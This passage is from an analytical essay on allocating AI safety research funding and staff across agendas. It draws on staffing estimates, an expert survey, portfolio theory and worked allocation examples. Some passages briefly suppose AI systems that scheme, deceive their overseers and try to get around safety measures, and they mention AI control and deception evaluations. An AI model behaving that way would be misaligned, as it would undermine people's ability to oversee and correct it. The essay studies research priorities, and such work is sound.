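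| Group | Agendas | Estimated staff | Share of staff | Staff per agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | 1 | 500 | 20% | 500 |
| Other black-box methods | 16 | 613 | 24% | 38 |
| White-box methods (interpretability) | 14 | 659 | 26% | 47 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 526 | 21% | 44 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 64 | 3% | 21 |
| Using AI to solve the problem | 4 | 50 | 2% | 13 |
| Systems of several AIs | 6 | 53 | 2% | 9 |
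| Theory | 8 | 44 | 2% | 5 |

Iterative alignment adjusts a model's behavior by training it on judgments of its outputs. Teams that prepare commercial models for release do most of this work. About as many people work on it as on the 37 smallest agendas combined, and more than ten times as many as on all eight theory agendas combined. The six largest agendas have 42% of the staff, while the smaller half of the agendas have 14%. Eighteen agendas have ten people or fewer. An equal split would give each agenda about 39 people and would require about 40% of the staff to change agendas.

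These figures are very rough, but no plausible correction would make the spread look even. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and some ranges span a factor of ten, such as 5 to 50 people for AI control (ways of getting useful work safely out of models that may be trying to cause harm). The total of about 2,500 also counts some people more than once, because the same researcher can appear under several agendas. A separate count came to only about 600 technical researchers in 2025, but it was limited mostly to organizations known for AI safety work and left out many people at universities and companies who do similar work under another name.

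Much of this spread doesn't come from any funder's decision about safety. AI companies pay for iterative alignment, which also makes their products more useful. An outside funder, such as a charitable foundation, can choose where to add people but can't move those 500 to agent foundations. A more realistic equal split for such a funder leaves out iterative alignment, which gives about 32 people per agenda.

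### How funders choose

Money is harder to trace than people. Arb Research doesn't collate public funding figures, but its review names funders for most agendas. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also paid for the review, is listed as a funder of 26 agendas, more than a third of the total. If its staff misjudge a general question, such as how soon dangerous systems will arrive, the mistake can affect many agendas at once, so seventy agendas with one main funder are less diversified than their number suggests.

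Coefficient Giving chooses some of the work it funds through open calls. In early 2025 it invited proposals in 21 research areas and planned to spend $40 million on them, according to *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025). An equal split would have given each area about $1.9 million. In an open call, the funder decides which areas are eligible, but the amount each receives depends partly on who applies and how good their proposals are. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also invites outside proposals through its Alignment Project.

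The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closer to explicit optimization. Its recommenders state how the value of another dollar to each applicant falls as the applicant receives more, and the fund uses these curves to calculate grants. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to project A at 10 and the first dollar to project B at 6, and the value of a further dollar to either project falls steadily to zero at $1 million. The best way to split $1 million is to give $625,000 to A and $375,000 to B, because the next dollar is then worth the same to both. If the first dollar to A is really worth only 8, the best split is about 57/43 instead of 62.5/37.5. The falling curves keep the error from producing an extreme allocation, whereas the plug-in rule in finance has no such protection.

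The recommenders still have to guess both the height and the slope of each curve.

### What 53 experts thought of 105 areas

O'Brien and colleagues made the most systematic attempt so far to collect such guesses. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Most of those invited had written papers that O'Brien's team used as examples of the areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded. Each chose the broad categories they knew best and rated the areas within them.

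Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about a research area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average importance rating by the average tractability rating to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

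The table shows the top five areas and some others, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing models for scheming, deception, persuasion and awareness of their situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
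| 4 | Tools for overseeing what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting unmeasured or hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
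| 76 | Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The top area's rank is based on only three ratings of importance and four of tractability. One more respondent answering "neutral" to both questions would have moved it down to joint ninth. Of the 76 areas with enough answers to rank, 29 had only three or four ratings of importance, and the median area had six.

O'Brien and colleagues also list the 15 most promising areas, which they describe as averaging at least 4 on both questions. Two of these areas average only 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. Applying the rule as stated would replace them with the areas ranked 16th and 19th, which are communication between AI agents and aligning models with a plurality of values.

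How many of the differences in rank are larger than the noise? If I and T are the averages for importance and tractability, v_I and v_T the variances of the individual ratings, and n_I and n_T the numbers of ratings, the variance of the error in a promise score is roughly

T²v_I/n_I + I²v_T/n_T.

The survey gives variances for only 15 areas, the five with the most agreement and the ten with the least. The variances average about 0.4 in the first group and about 2 in the second. Suppose two highly ranked areas each have four ratings on each question, with a variance of 0.5, which is close to the best agreement in the survey. Their scores would have to differ by about 6 points to be significantly different by the usual standard, which is the gap between first place and 27th. With a variance of 1, they would have to differ by about 8 points, which is more than the gap between first place and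 40th.

Across the whole ranking, a variance of 1 would mean that errors in the scores have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the scores themselves. The ratio of the squares of these figures implies that about 40% of the variation between areas would be noise and 60% real. Just over a fifth of the 2,850 possible pairs of areas differ by more than the noise can readily explain. The survey can therefore be used to separate the top of the list from the bottom, but it provides very little evidence about whether an area belongs in 5th place or 25th.

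Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities and mostly agreed, so its score of 18.59 is uncertain by only about 1.6 points either way. The score for circuit analysis, 10.86, could be off by nearly 6 points. The published variance for its importance implies that at least one of the seven respondents strongly agreed with the statement about its importance and at least one strongly disagreed, so the average of 3.43 is a poor summary of their views.

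The ratings within a category also aren't independent, since the same people usually rated all of its areas. Every area on interactions between AI agents made the top 30, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign of growing concern about these interactions. But no area in this category had more than seven ratings, so the result may reflect a few enthusiasts. Self-selection doesn't always raise a field's ratings, though. The people who chose to rate the theory of deep learning rated three of its four areas so low that they took the last three places.

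The five-point scale is a more serious problem for anyone dividing a budget. A respondent who thinks one area would cut the risk by 5% and another by 50% might strongly agree in both cases that the reduction is significant. If a funder divided money among the 76 areas in proportion to their promise scores, the top-scoring area would get 2.0% and the lowest-scoring 0.4%, compared with 1.3% under an equal split. Shrinking the scores by 40% to allow for noise would narrow this range to between 1.8% and 0.8%. But the shares are this close largely because of the scale. How much value an even split loses depends mostly on whether the best agenda is twice or a hundred times as valuable as a typical one, which the survey can't show.

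Twenty-nine areas, including evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research and everything under privacy and fairness, had too few answers to rank. A funder who followed the ranking would give these areas nothing, even though they were left out for lack of answers and not because they were judged to have little value. The survey is also old for this field. O'Brien and colleagues note that new problems with reasoning models had appeared before they published.

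Current staffing matches the survey ratings only in places. Evaluations of dangerous abilities rated well, and Arb Research estimates that more than 100 people work on capability evaluations. Reverse engineering has one of the largest staffs, at 100 to 200 people, but the closest area in the survey ranked 60th. The theory and tools for aligning several AIs rated highly, but the two agendas on that subject have only 20 to 25 people between them. The field may be overstaffing reverse engineering and neglecting the alignment of several AIs, or six or seven raters may be too few to rely on.

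### The case for a portfolio

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made the case for spreading effort in a 2017 blog post, *Portfolio approach to AI safety research*. Nobody yet knows how advanced AI systems will work, so researchers have to make assumptions about them. If different teams work under different assumptions, some research will turn out to be useless, but somebody is more likely to have worked on the right problem.

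The agendas make very different assumptions. According to Arb Research, the case for iterative alignment relies on things going fairly smoothly. For example, it assumes that models don't learn to deceive without practice, and that training a model to do what people want also gets rid of what they don't want. AI control assumes instead that early powerful models may be misaligned and actively trying to get around safety measures. If the first set of assumptions fails, the work of more than 500 people could lose much of its value at once, and control would be most useful in that case. Each agenda therefore provides a hedge against the other's failure, which two similar interpretability projects would not.

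This is a reason to fund both, but how much each should get depends on how likely each case is. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 70% chance that things will go smoothly, that each agenda helps only in its own case, and that its benefit there grows with the square root of the money. The best split is then 84% for iterative alignment and 16% for control. An equal split would be best only if the two cases were equally likely.

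The next researcher to join an agenda with five people probably adds more than the next to join one with 500, if the agendas are otherwise equally good. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that without guidance, funders and newcomers will follow the most visible labs and the prevailing approaches, crowding out less publicized work that might do more good. By this argument, an outside funder should give small agendas more than an equal share of new money, because they start with so much less.

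Spreading researchers across agendas also makes it easier to expand an agenda that later looks promising. If its last few researchers have already left, someone has to train new ones. Keeping five people on an agenda takes little effort compared with the hundreds working on the largest ones, but it only helps if those five are good enough to notice when the prospects change.

None of these arguments relies on the finding that 1/N often beats optimized portfolios. Krakovna uses the word "portfolio", but she argues for covering different assumptions, which would make sense even if a funder could perfectly estimate the probability of each one. O'Brien and colleagues instead try to improve the estimates. Using the finance result to argue for equal funding of agendas therefore requires a separate justification for applying it outside finance.

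### The case for concentration

The strongest practical objection to spreading money is that small amounts may buy very little. O'Brien and colleagues asked about tractability at $10 million. If Coefficient Giving had divided its $40 million equally over 70 agendas, each would have received about $570,000, or 6% of $10 million, whereas the same total could have given four areas $10 million each.

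For some problems, even $10 million may be too little. Experts rated access control, which protects a model's parameters from theft, at an average of 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Supply-chain security scored 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such work probably needs larger programs lasting several years. An equal split could then leave every expensive project without enough staff and equipment to do anything useful.

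Time can also favor concentration. Arb Research lists the dates by which company leaders expect AI to fully automate AI research and development, and the earliest is mid-2027. Someone who believes this has little reason to support an agenda that needs ten years of theoretical work, however good it might be in a slower world. (A believer in slow progress could reach the opposite conclusion, and both would be concentrating.)

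Some people think they know enough to rule out certain agendas. Critics argue, for example, that interpretability won't reliably detect deceptive AI, and that existing tests of unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) are inconclusive. A funder who finds such an argument convincing shouldn't fund the agenda just to cover every agenda. But the experts' disagreement about circuit analysis is a reason to be cautious about ruling agendas out, since at least one expert would have excluded it and at least one other would have put it near the top.

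Finally, the allocation that matters is the whole field's, rather than any one donor's. A donor who split $100,000 among 70 agendas would give each about $1,400 and spend much of the effort on paperwork. The donor could add more to the field's diversity by giving everything to one good project that other funders have missed. Many donors with different views can each concentrate their giving and still produce a well-spread total, but this works badly if they all read the same survey and choose the same five areas.

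Most of the arguments for concentration are about grant size or a particular donor's position, so a large foundation could accept them and still support many agendas. The arguments about timelines and about ruling out agendas are harder to reconcile with a broad portfolio, because they depend on the donor trusting its own estimates.

### Where research gives feedback

Funders can improve on their guesses as results come in, and for some agendas this can happen quite quickly. The clearest example of a change of course comes from interpretability. Sparse autoencoders break down a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that each one corresponds to a concept a person can understand. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from trying them on practical tasks. On one task, detecting harmful requests, simpler detectors did better. The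 team announced that it was giving this research lower priority.

Members of the team later proposed what they called a pragmatic vision for interpretability. This work applies light tools to concrete safety problems, such as finding a model's hidden goals, and checks progress on test tasks, without first trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work on it. The experts surveyed a few months earlier had also leaned toward this approach. They agreed closely that validating and applying interpretability methods was promising, and ranked it 13th, but were deeply divided over circuits.

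But the rest of the field didn't all follow. Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 people were still working on sparse autoencoders and related methods, and counted 44 outputs from them in the year to November 2025, compared with three for pragmatic interpretability. Some of this work predates the negative results, and some of it found uses for the tool, such as steering a model's behavior with well-chosen features. A method that fails to detect harmful requests may still be useful for other things, but the failure does justify giving it a smaller share of effort, which no one could have concluded from arguments alone.

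Feedback comes even faster for safeguards against misuse because people can attack them, so a funder can see within months whether a defense withstands attack. Anthropic tested one set of filters against thousands of hours of attempts to bypass them, and other researchers publish attacks on chains of such defenses.

Researchers can also check one evaluation against another. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that his group's tests for the supposed building blocks of scheming had been of limited use in predicting results on tests for scheming itself. This gives funders reason to put less weight on the building-block tests, much as a fund manager would on an indicator that turned out not to forecast returns.

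Theoretical agendas get less feedback, but some have a specific target. Researchers working on heuristic explanations aim to predict a neural network's behavior from its structure at least as accurately as they could by running it on many samples. They can therefore tell whether they are making progress, even if they can't yet show that success would make a powerful AI safe.

All this feedback is about intermediate results. A detector can outperform other detectors on today's models and fail on a later model that has learned to hide its intentions, so a funder who shifts money towards whatever tests well may end up favoring agendas that are easy to test. This problem could be large, because by Arb Research's labels, many of the agendas it tags, including control, debate and most of the tagged theory, are aimed at the worst case, in which AI systems seek power and skillfully deceive their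 overseers. Researchers can imitate that case by training or instructing a model to misbehave, but they choose how it misbehaves.

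## What the cases share and whether the finance result carries over to AI safety

An investor who picks a bad stock loses money within months, and money is what the investor cares about. A funder of AI safety research gets test results on today's models, which may be weak evidence about the systems the funder is worried about. The table compares the cases on feedback and four other factors that affect how well an equal split does.

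| | Data per option | How similar the true payoffs are | Screening beforehand | Returns to more money | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment portfolios | Usually 60 to 120 monthly returns | Often similar within one stock market | Market prices reflect what other investors know | Linear for most investors | Monthly, in money |
| Retirement saving | Decades of returns on stocks and bonds | Stocks and bonds differ in kind, funds of one type much less | The employer picks the funds | Linear | Monthly, but the final result comes decades later |
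| Combined forecasts | Often a few dozen past errors | Usually similar, with shared mistakes | Panels consist mostly of professionals | No budget, and small errors in the weights cost little | As soon as the outcome is known |
| Research grants | A few reviews of each proposal | Very unequal, judging by citations | Reviewers reject weak proposals | Probably diminishing for large grants | Citations, after some years |
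| AI safety agendas | A few expert ratings and no final results | Unknown, possibly very unequal | Depends on who draws up the list | Probably diminishing, with a minimum scale for some work | Months for tests on current models, perhaps never for the real aim |

Equal weighting has its best record in the portfolio and forecasting studies, where the options are often similar. In the stock market, competition helps to create that similarity. When a stock looks underpriced, investors buy it, which raises its price and lowers its future return, so stocks with similar risks tend to have similar expected returns. AI safety agendas have no market price that adjusts in this way. Researchers do move towards promising work, and crowding reduces what each additional researcher adds, but people retrain slowly, and many work on whatever their employer needs.

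Knowing little about the payoffs of AI safety agendas isn't enough on its own to justify spreading money evenly over them, though it is the reason people usually give.

### Two agendas and an uncertain ranking

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose one agenda has a value of 1.2 and another 0.8. The funder knows these two values but not which agenda has which, and its guess about which is better is right with probability p.

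If returns are linear, an agenda with twice the money produces twice the benefit. An equal split produces (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1. Putting everything into the favorite produces 1.2 if the guess is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, which averages 0.8 + 0.4p when the guess has probability p of being right. This average equals 1 at p = 0.5 and exceeds 1 at any higher p, so even a guess that is right 51% of the time beats an equal split. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* states the general rule that maximizing a linear objective always leads to putting everything in one place. Justifying a split therefore requires a nonlinearity somewhere.

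Diminishing returns are the most obvious reason an equal split might do better. Suppose an agenda of value a produces a√x from a share x of the budget. The equal split now produces (1.2 + 0.8) × √0.5 = 1.414. The best split gives each agenda a share proportional to a², which is 69/31, and produces 1.442. If the funder has the ranking backwards and puts 69% into the weaker agenda, the result is 1.331. Treating the guess as certain therefore beats the equal split on average only if p, the probability that the ranking is right, exceeds (1.414 − 1.331)/(1.442 − 1.331), or about 0.75.

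The threshold is that high because the equal split lies halfway between the right allocation and its reverse. The loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best split, so if the equal split loses one unit, the reversed allocation loses about four. A funder who moves from the equal split to the allocation they think is best therefore gains one unit if they are right and loses about three more if they have it reversed.

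But a funder that doubts its guess has no reason to act as though it were certain. It can shrink the two values towards each other. At p = 0.6, the favorite is worth 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04 on average and the other agenda 0.96. The best split for those values puts 54% into the favorite. It beats the equal split by less than 0.1%, which is hardly worth the trouble, but in expectation it never does worse, whatever p is, as long as the funder has p right. (Tu and Zhou's mixtures of an estimated portfolio with 1/N rest on the same idea.)

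The next table repeats the calculation for other values of p, and for a pair of agendas worth 1.8 and 0.2. It gives the expected gain or loss compared with an equal split.

| Chance the ranking is right | 1.2 and 0.8, guess taken as certain | 1.2 and 0.8, guess shrunk | 1.8 and 0.2, guess taken as certain | 1.8 and 0.2, guess shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.9% | 0 | −21.9% | 0 |
| 60% | −1.2% | +0.1% | −11.9% | +1.3% |
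| 70% | −0.4% | +0.3% | −1.9% | +5.0% |
| 80% | +0.4% | +0.7% | +8.1% | +10.9% |
| 90% | +1.2% | +1.3% | +18.1% | +18.7% |
| 100% | +2.0% | +2.0% | +28.1% | +28.1% |

Perfect knowledge of the agendas' values gains only 2% over an equal split when those values are close. If one agenda is nine times as valuable as the other, a ranking that is right 80% of the time gains about 11% once the funder shrinks its estimates to allow for error, and the funder should put 89% of the money into the agenda it ranks first.

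There is a simple formula behind the shrunk columns. If the values are 1 + d and 1 − d, the gain is

√(1 + m²) − 1, with m = d(2p − 1).

So the difference in value and the reliability of the guess matter only through their product. A guess that is right 60% of the time between options worth 1.8 and 0.2 has the same expected value as one that is right 90% of the time between options worth 1.2 and 0.8. Showing that the estimates are noisy therefore doesn't settle the question, because the answer also depends on how much the options differ in value.

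Suppose experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with agendas' true values, as an earlier example assumed for reviewers' scores and grants. If both follow a bell curve, the higher-rated of two agendas is really better about 56% of the time (p = 0.56). Even with values of 1.8 and 0.2, the best split is then only about 60/40 and gains less than half a percent, so a funder choosing between two agendas loses almost nothing by splitting evenly.

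The result also depends on how fast returns diminish. If an agenda with share x produces a·x^β, the best shares are proportional to a^(1/(1 − β)). For the agendas worth 1.2 and 0.8, when the ranking is known, the best split is 62/38 if β is 0.2, 69/31 if it is 0.5 and 88/12 if it is 0.8. As β approaches 1, returns become nearly linear and the better agenda's best share approaches 100%.

This helps in judging a proposal that Gavin Leech makes in *We can do better than argmax* (2022). He wrote the post with Jan Kulveit for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. "Argmax" means giving everything to the top option. Leech prefers "softmax", which gives each option a share that rises exponentially with its estimated value. A setting called the temperature controls how even the shares are, from equal shares at the highest temperature to everything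 for the top option at the lowest. He wants the community to start at a high temperature, when it knows little, and lower it as it learns.

The shares in the previous example are also a softmax, applied to the logarithm of each agenda's value with a temperature of 1 − β. That temperature depends only on how fast returns diminish, and the funder accounts for uncertainty earlier, by shrinking the values. In Leech's version, uncertainty is the reason to raise the temperature. That would be a mistake for a single decision with linear returns, because funding only the favorite still has the highest expected value, but it makes more sense for a series of decisions, because spreading money over many options also provides information about them.

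*Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* suggests another method, working out the best action under each possible model of the world and then averaging the actions. In the square-root example with p = 0.6, averaging 69/31 and 31/69 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 54/46, almost exactly the shrunk split. With linear returns, the method gives 60/40, which produces 1.008 on average, while backing only the favorite would produce 1.04. The post raises the concern that the method lets in risk aversion "through the backdoor."

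A third possibility is that an agenda produces nothing until it has enough money. If each of the two agendas needs 60% of the budget to produce anything, an equal split produces nothing, and the funder would do better to fund only one, even if it were picked at random.

### The optimizer's curse

A funder that ranks 70 agendas and backs the top one should expect to be disappointed, even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Broadie described the same selection effect for securities. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the contractor who wins with the lowest bid has often underestimated the cost.

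With three options of equal true value, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors. With 30 options, it is too high by about twice the standard deviation, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper on the optimizer's curse gives revised figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighboring values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, and the top-ranked option is the best one 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, these figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported.

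The disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, which is also when the choice between them doesn't matter. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a related point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he argues that the curse lies in a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions are worth, which will be too optimistic, and not in the decisions themselves. A funder that forgets this will promise its donors too much, and may fund research when the money should have gone to something else, but it won't necessarily pick the wrong agenda.

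Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior expectation. In the simplest case, the estimate keeps a fraction α of its distance from the prior, with

α = 1/(1 + σ_e²/σ_t²),

where σ_e is the typical error in the estimate and σ_t the spread of true values. If every option has the same α and the same prior, the correction pulls all the estimates in by the same proportion and leaves their order alone. The order can change only if some estimates are more reliable than others, or if the funder expected more from some options to begin with.

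A reader's comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. The first is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine boxes contain 45 coins, including the one labeled 60. Someone who saw only the labels could have suspected that these boxes held similar amounts, because the nine numbers have a variance of 71.5 and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so almost all the variation is noise. Shrinking the labels toward their mean by the right amount lowers the 60 to about 49, just below the 50 in the accurately labeled box.

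In the expert survey of 105 AI safety research areas, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first with a score of 21.25, based on three or four ratings per question. Detecting hidden abilities scored 18.59, based on sixteen. A funder who uses the raw ranking treats both scores as equally reliable. Correcting for noise in the ratings moves each score toward the middle of the ranking, which was around 13.4, and moves scores based on fewer ratings further. If individual ratings have a variance of 1, the first score keeps about 40% of its distance from the middle and the second keeps about 78%. The corrected scores are then 16.5 and 17.4, so the two areas trade places. If the variance is only 0.5, the first area stays ahead by about 0.3 points.

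The remedy needs numbers that nobody has for AI safety agendas. Several readers of the same post ask where the prior would come from, and a badly wrong prior can do more harm than the curse. We can use the survey to make a rough guess at how much raters disagree, but not at the size of the error they share.

### How agendas differ from assets

An investor in the finance studies will accept a lower average return to reduce variance, which is by itself a reason to hold several assets. A funder who wants to reduce the probability of a catastrophe as far as possible has no comparable reason to prefer a smaller but more predictable reduction.

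Readers of *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, a post that applies Pflug and colleagues' theorem to donations, noticed the same gap. One asks why a donor who can't tell the options apart should prefer an equal split to giving everything to one option chosen at random. The post's author replies that the theorem probably relies on risk aversion. The author adds that diminishing returns might also justify an equal split for donors who aren't averse to risk, but that this wouldn't follow from the theorem, which assumes constant returns.

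So one of the main reasons for diversifying in finance largely disappears, and the case for diversifying has to rest instead on diminishing returns, which matter little to an ordinary investor. Krakovna's argument for covering different assumptions also depends on diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one agenda's assumptions hold and a 40% chance that another's do. If all the money goes to the first, the field fully funds the right research 60% of the time. An even split always funds the right research, but with half the money, so it is better only if half the money buys more than 60% of the progress. With square-root returns it buys 71% and Krakovna's argument holds, but with linear returns it buys only 50% and the argument fails.

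Agendas also can't be sold short, so a funder can't give one a negative weight. They should therefore be compared with the portfolios that DeMiguel and colleagues built without short sales, which performed much closer to 1/N and sometimes beat it. The figure of 3,000 months doesn't carry over either, because the formula behind it assumes that any weight is possible and that the investor has a history of returns, and neither is true for agendas.

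Unlike investing in stocks, some research needs a minimum scale. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) argues that effective altruists' methods for assessing charities assume that benefits vary smoothly with the scale of an activity, and that this assumption is false in many contexts.

Suppose a funder has $40 million and many equally promising agendas. Each agenda needs $1 million for staff and equipment before it produces anything, and its benefit then grows with the square root of any further funding. Splitting the money equally among n agendas produces √(40n − n²) units of benefit. That is 6.2 for one agenda, 17.3 for ten, 20 for twenty, 17.3 again for thirty, and nothing for forty, because the start-up costs then use up the whole budget. The funder therefore does best by giving twenty agendas $2 million each. If there are 70 agendas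 to choose from, the funder has to leave out 50, and deciding which ones takes the kind of judgment that 1/N was supposed to make unnecessary.

### One funder's share and the field's

An investor deciding whether to split evenly can mostly ignore what other investors own. But a research funder adds money to work that others already fund, so splitting its own budget evenly can leave the field's total funding far from even.

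Suppose two agendas are equally valuable, and the benefit from each grows with the square root of its total funding. Others already spend $9 million on the first and $1 million on the second, and a funder has $2 million to add. An equal split raises the total benefit by (√10 − √9) + (√2 − √1) = 0.58. Giving everything to the second agenda raises it by √3 − √1 = 0.73, or 27% more. Even if the first agenda were twice as valuable, the second should get 70% of the new money.

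If returns grow with the square root of staff and the agendas are equally valuable, the next researcher adds ten times as much to an agenda with five people as to iterative alignment, which has 500. Someone who thinks both deserve the same amount of new money is assuming that iterative alignment is about ten times as valuable, or that very small teams work badly. Either could be true, but a funder who splits evenly "because nobody knows" is unknowingly making assumptions about both the agendas' relative value and how well small teams work.

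Leech draws the same distinction between marginal and total allocation. A small donor needs to know only what the next dollar does in each place, and can reasonably give everything to the best one. A funder large enough to move a field needs to know how returns change as funding grows, because its own money will change what the next dollar does. Leech would let some people work on the second and third options, even when everyone agrees on the ranking, to keep the top option from becoming overcrowded. He concedes that a group with perfect information and coordination could reach the same allocation by maximizing over the whole community's effort rather than over each person's choice.

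A post on Bayesian Investor Blog (2015) suggests that diversity among organizations working on risks from advanced AI can, in some cases, be valuable enough to override the usual presumption against splitting donations, even for a purely altruistic donor. It limits this to donors with more than a few thousand dollars to give and the time to evaluate several organizations. The post also expresses doubt that research organizations have the economies of scale that charities get from a well-known brand, which would favor smaller grants. However, this opinion dates from before anyone needed large computing clusters to study safety on leading models.

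### Changing the shares as results come in

The calculations so far treat the decision as final. In practice, a funder can revise its grants every year or two, which limits the harm from a mistake and gives the funder a reason to support agendas it has little confidence in.

As another illustration, suppose there are three agendas with linear returns, each worth either 1.8 or 0.2. The first has a 60% chance of being worth 1.8, and the other two have a 40% chance each. The funder spends the same budget in each of two years. After the first year, it learns the true value of any agenda that received at least a tenth of that year's budget.

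| First year | Second year | Expected total over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the favorite | The same | 2.32 |
| Equal shares | Everything to the best agenda found | 2.52 |
| Everything to the favorite | Stay if it is good, otherwise try another | 2.58 |
| 80% to the favorite, 10% to each of the others | Everything to the best agenda found | 2.67 |

Being willing to change course is worth more than choosing any particular split for the first year. The best plan funds all three agendas, but very unequally, because two of them need only enough money to show what they can do. An equal split spends more than necessary to find that out. If each agenda needed a third of the budget to produce an informative result, an equal split in the first year would be the only way to learn about all three.

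Naguib (2023), in *The Funder's Meta-Problem*, simulated a funder that repeatedly chooses among charitable programs. Funders who relied on a single study of each program's effectiveness achieved substantially less welfare than those who planned when to evaluate again. The gap between simple and more careful policies was larger when funders made decisions in a sequence. The effects of the simulated programs can eventually be measured, but a funder of research on deceptive AI can't count on being able to measure its effects.

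Reallocation has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Leech describes people who kept switching causes because the top two options were close and every bit of news reversed their order, and says that some lost years this way. He writes that Coefficient Giving made its funding pledges slow to change, both to build trust and to avoid following every such reversal. An investor can sell a stock in seconds, but a research group that loses its grant may break up, and the same people won't necessarily come back if the evidence later favors their work. A funder should therefore ask for stronger evidence before ending an agenda's funding than before reducing it.

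Slow feedback adds to the bias towards agendas that are easy to test. A funder who moves money after every result will gradually shift it away from theoretical agendas that produce results only every few years, however valuable they are. In the three-agenda example, the funder would in effect be treating the slow agenda's lack of results so far as evidence that it is bad.

### Replies on both sides

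Defenders of near-equal shares can answer that the shrunk split is safe only for a funder that knows p, the probability that its ranking is right, while an equal split doesn't require that knowledge. Suppose the funder thinks its ranking is right 80% of the time, when it is right only half the time. With agendas worth 1.8 and 0.2, it puts 89% of its budget into its favorite and does nearly 10% worse than an equal split. People who have spent years on a research agenda are not obviously good judges of their own reliability, and no record exists that would correct them.

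But the funder's self-assessment doesn't have to be very accurate. Acting on a supposed 80% still beats the equal split if the true figure is above about 64%. The funder can think it has roughly twice as much information as it really has and still do as well as the equal split. Equal shares also require judgment, because someone has to decide how many agendas to list, and the experts who disagree sharply about circuit analysis are unlikely to agree on that.

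The case against equal shares is stronger when there are many agendas and one is worth far more than the rest. With two agendas, perfect knowledge gains at most 41% over an equal split, even if one of them is worthless. With ten agendas that have square-root returns, where one is worth 100 and the other nine are worth 1 each, an equal split produces 34.5. A funder that can identify the valuable one half the time should put 87% of its money on its pick, which produces 54.1 on average, or 57% more than the equal split. Leech similarly concedes that going all in is much less bad when a few options are far better than the rest, as they are among global health charities.

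If that funder picks no better than chance, it loses 36% compared with the equal split. To come out ahead with 87% on its favorite, it has to be right at least 26% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A critic of equal shares therefore has to claim both that agendas differ enormously and that somebody can already identify the best ones well above chance. The first claim is quite plausible, since citations are very unequal even among ordinary research grants. The best evidence so far for the second is a survey in which the top-ranked area received only three ratings for importance.
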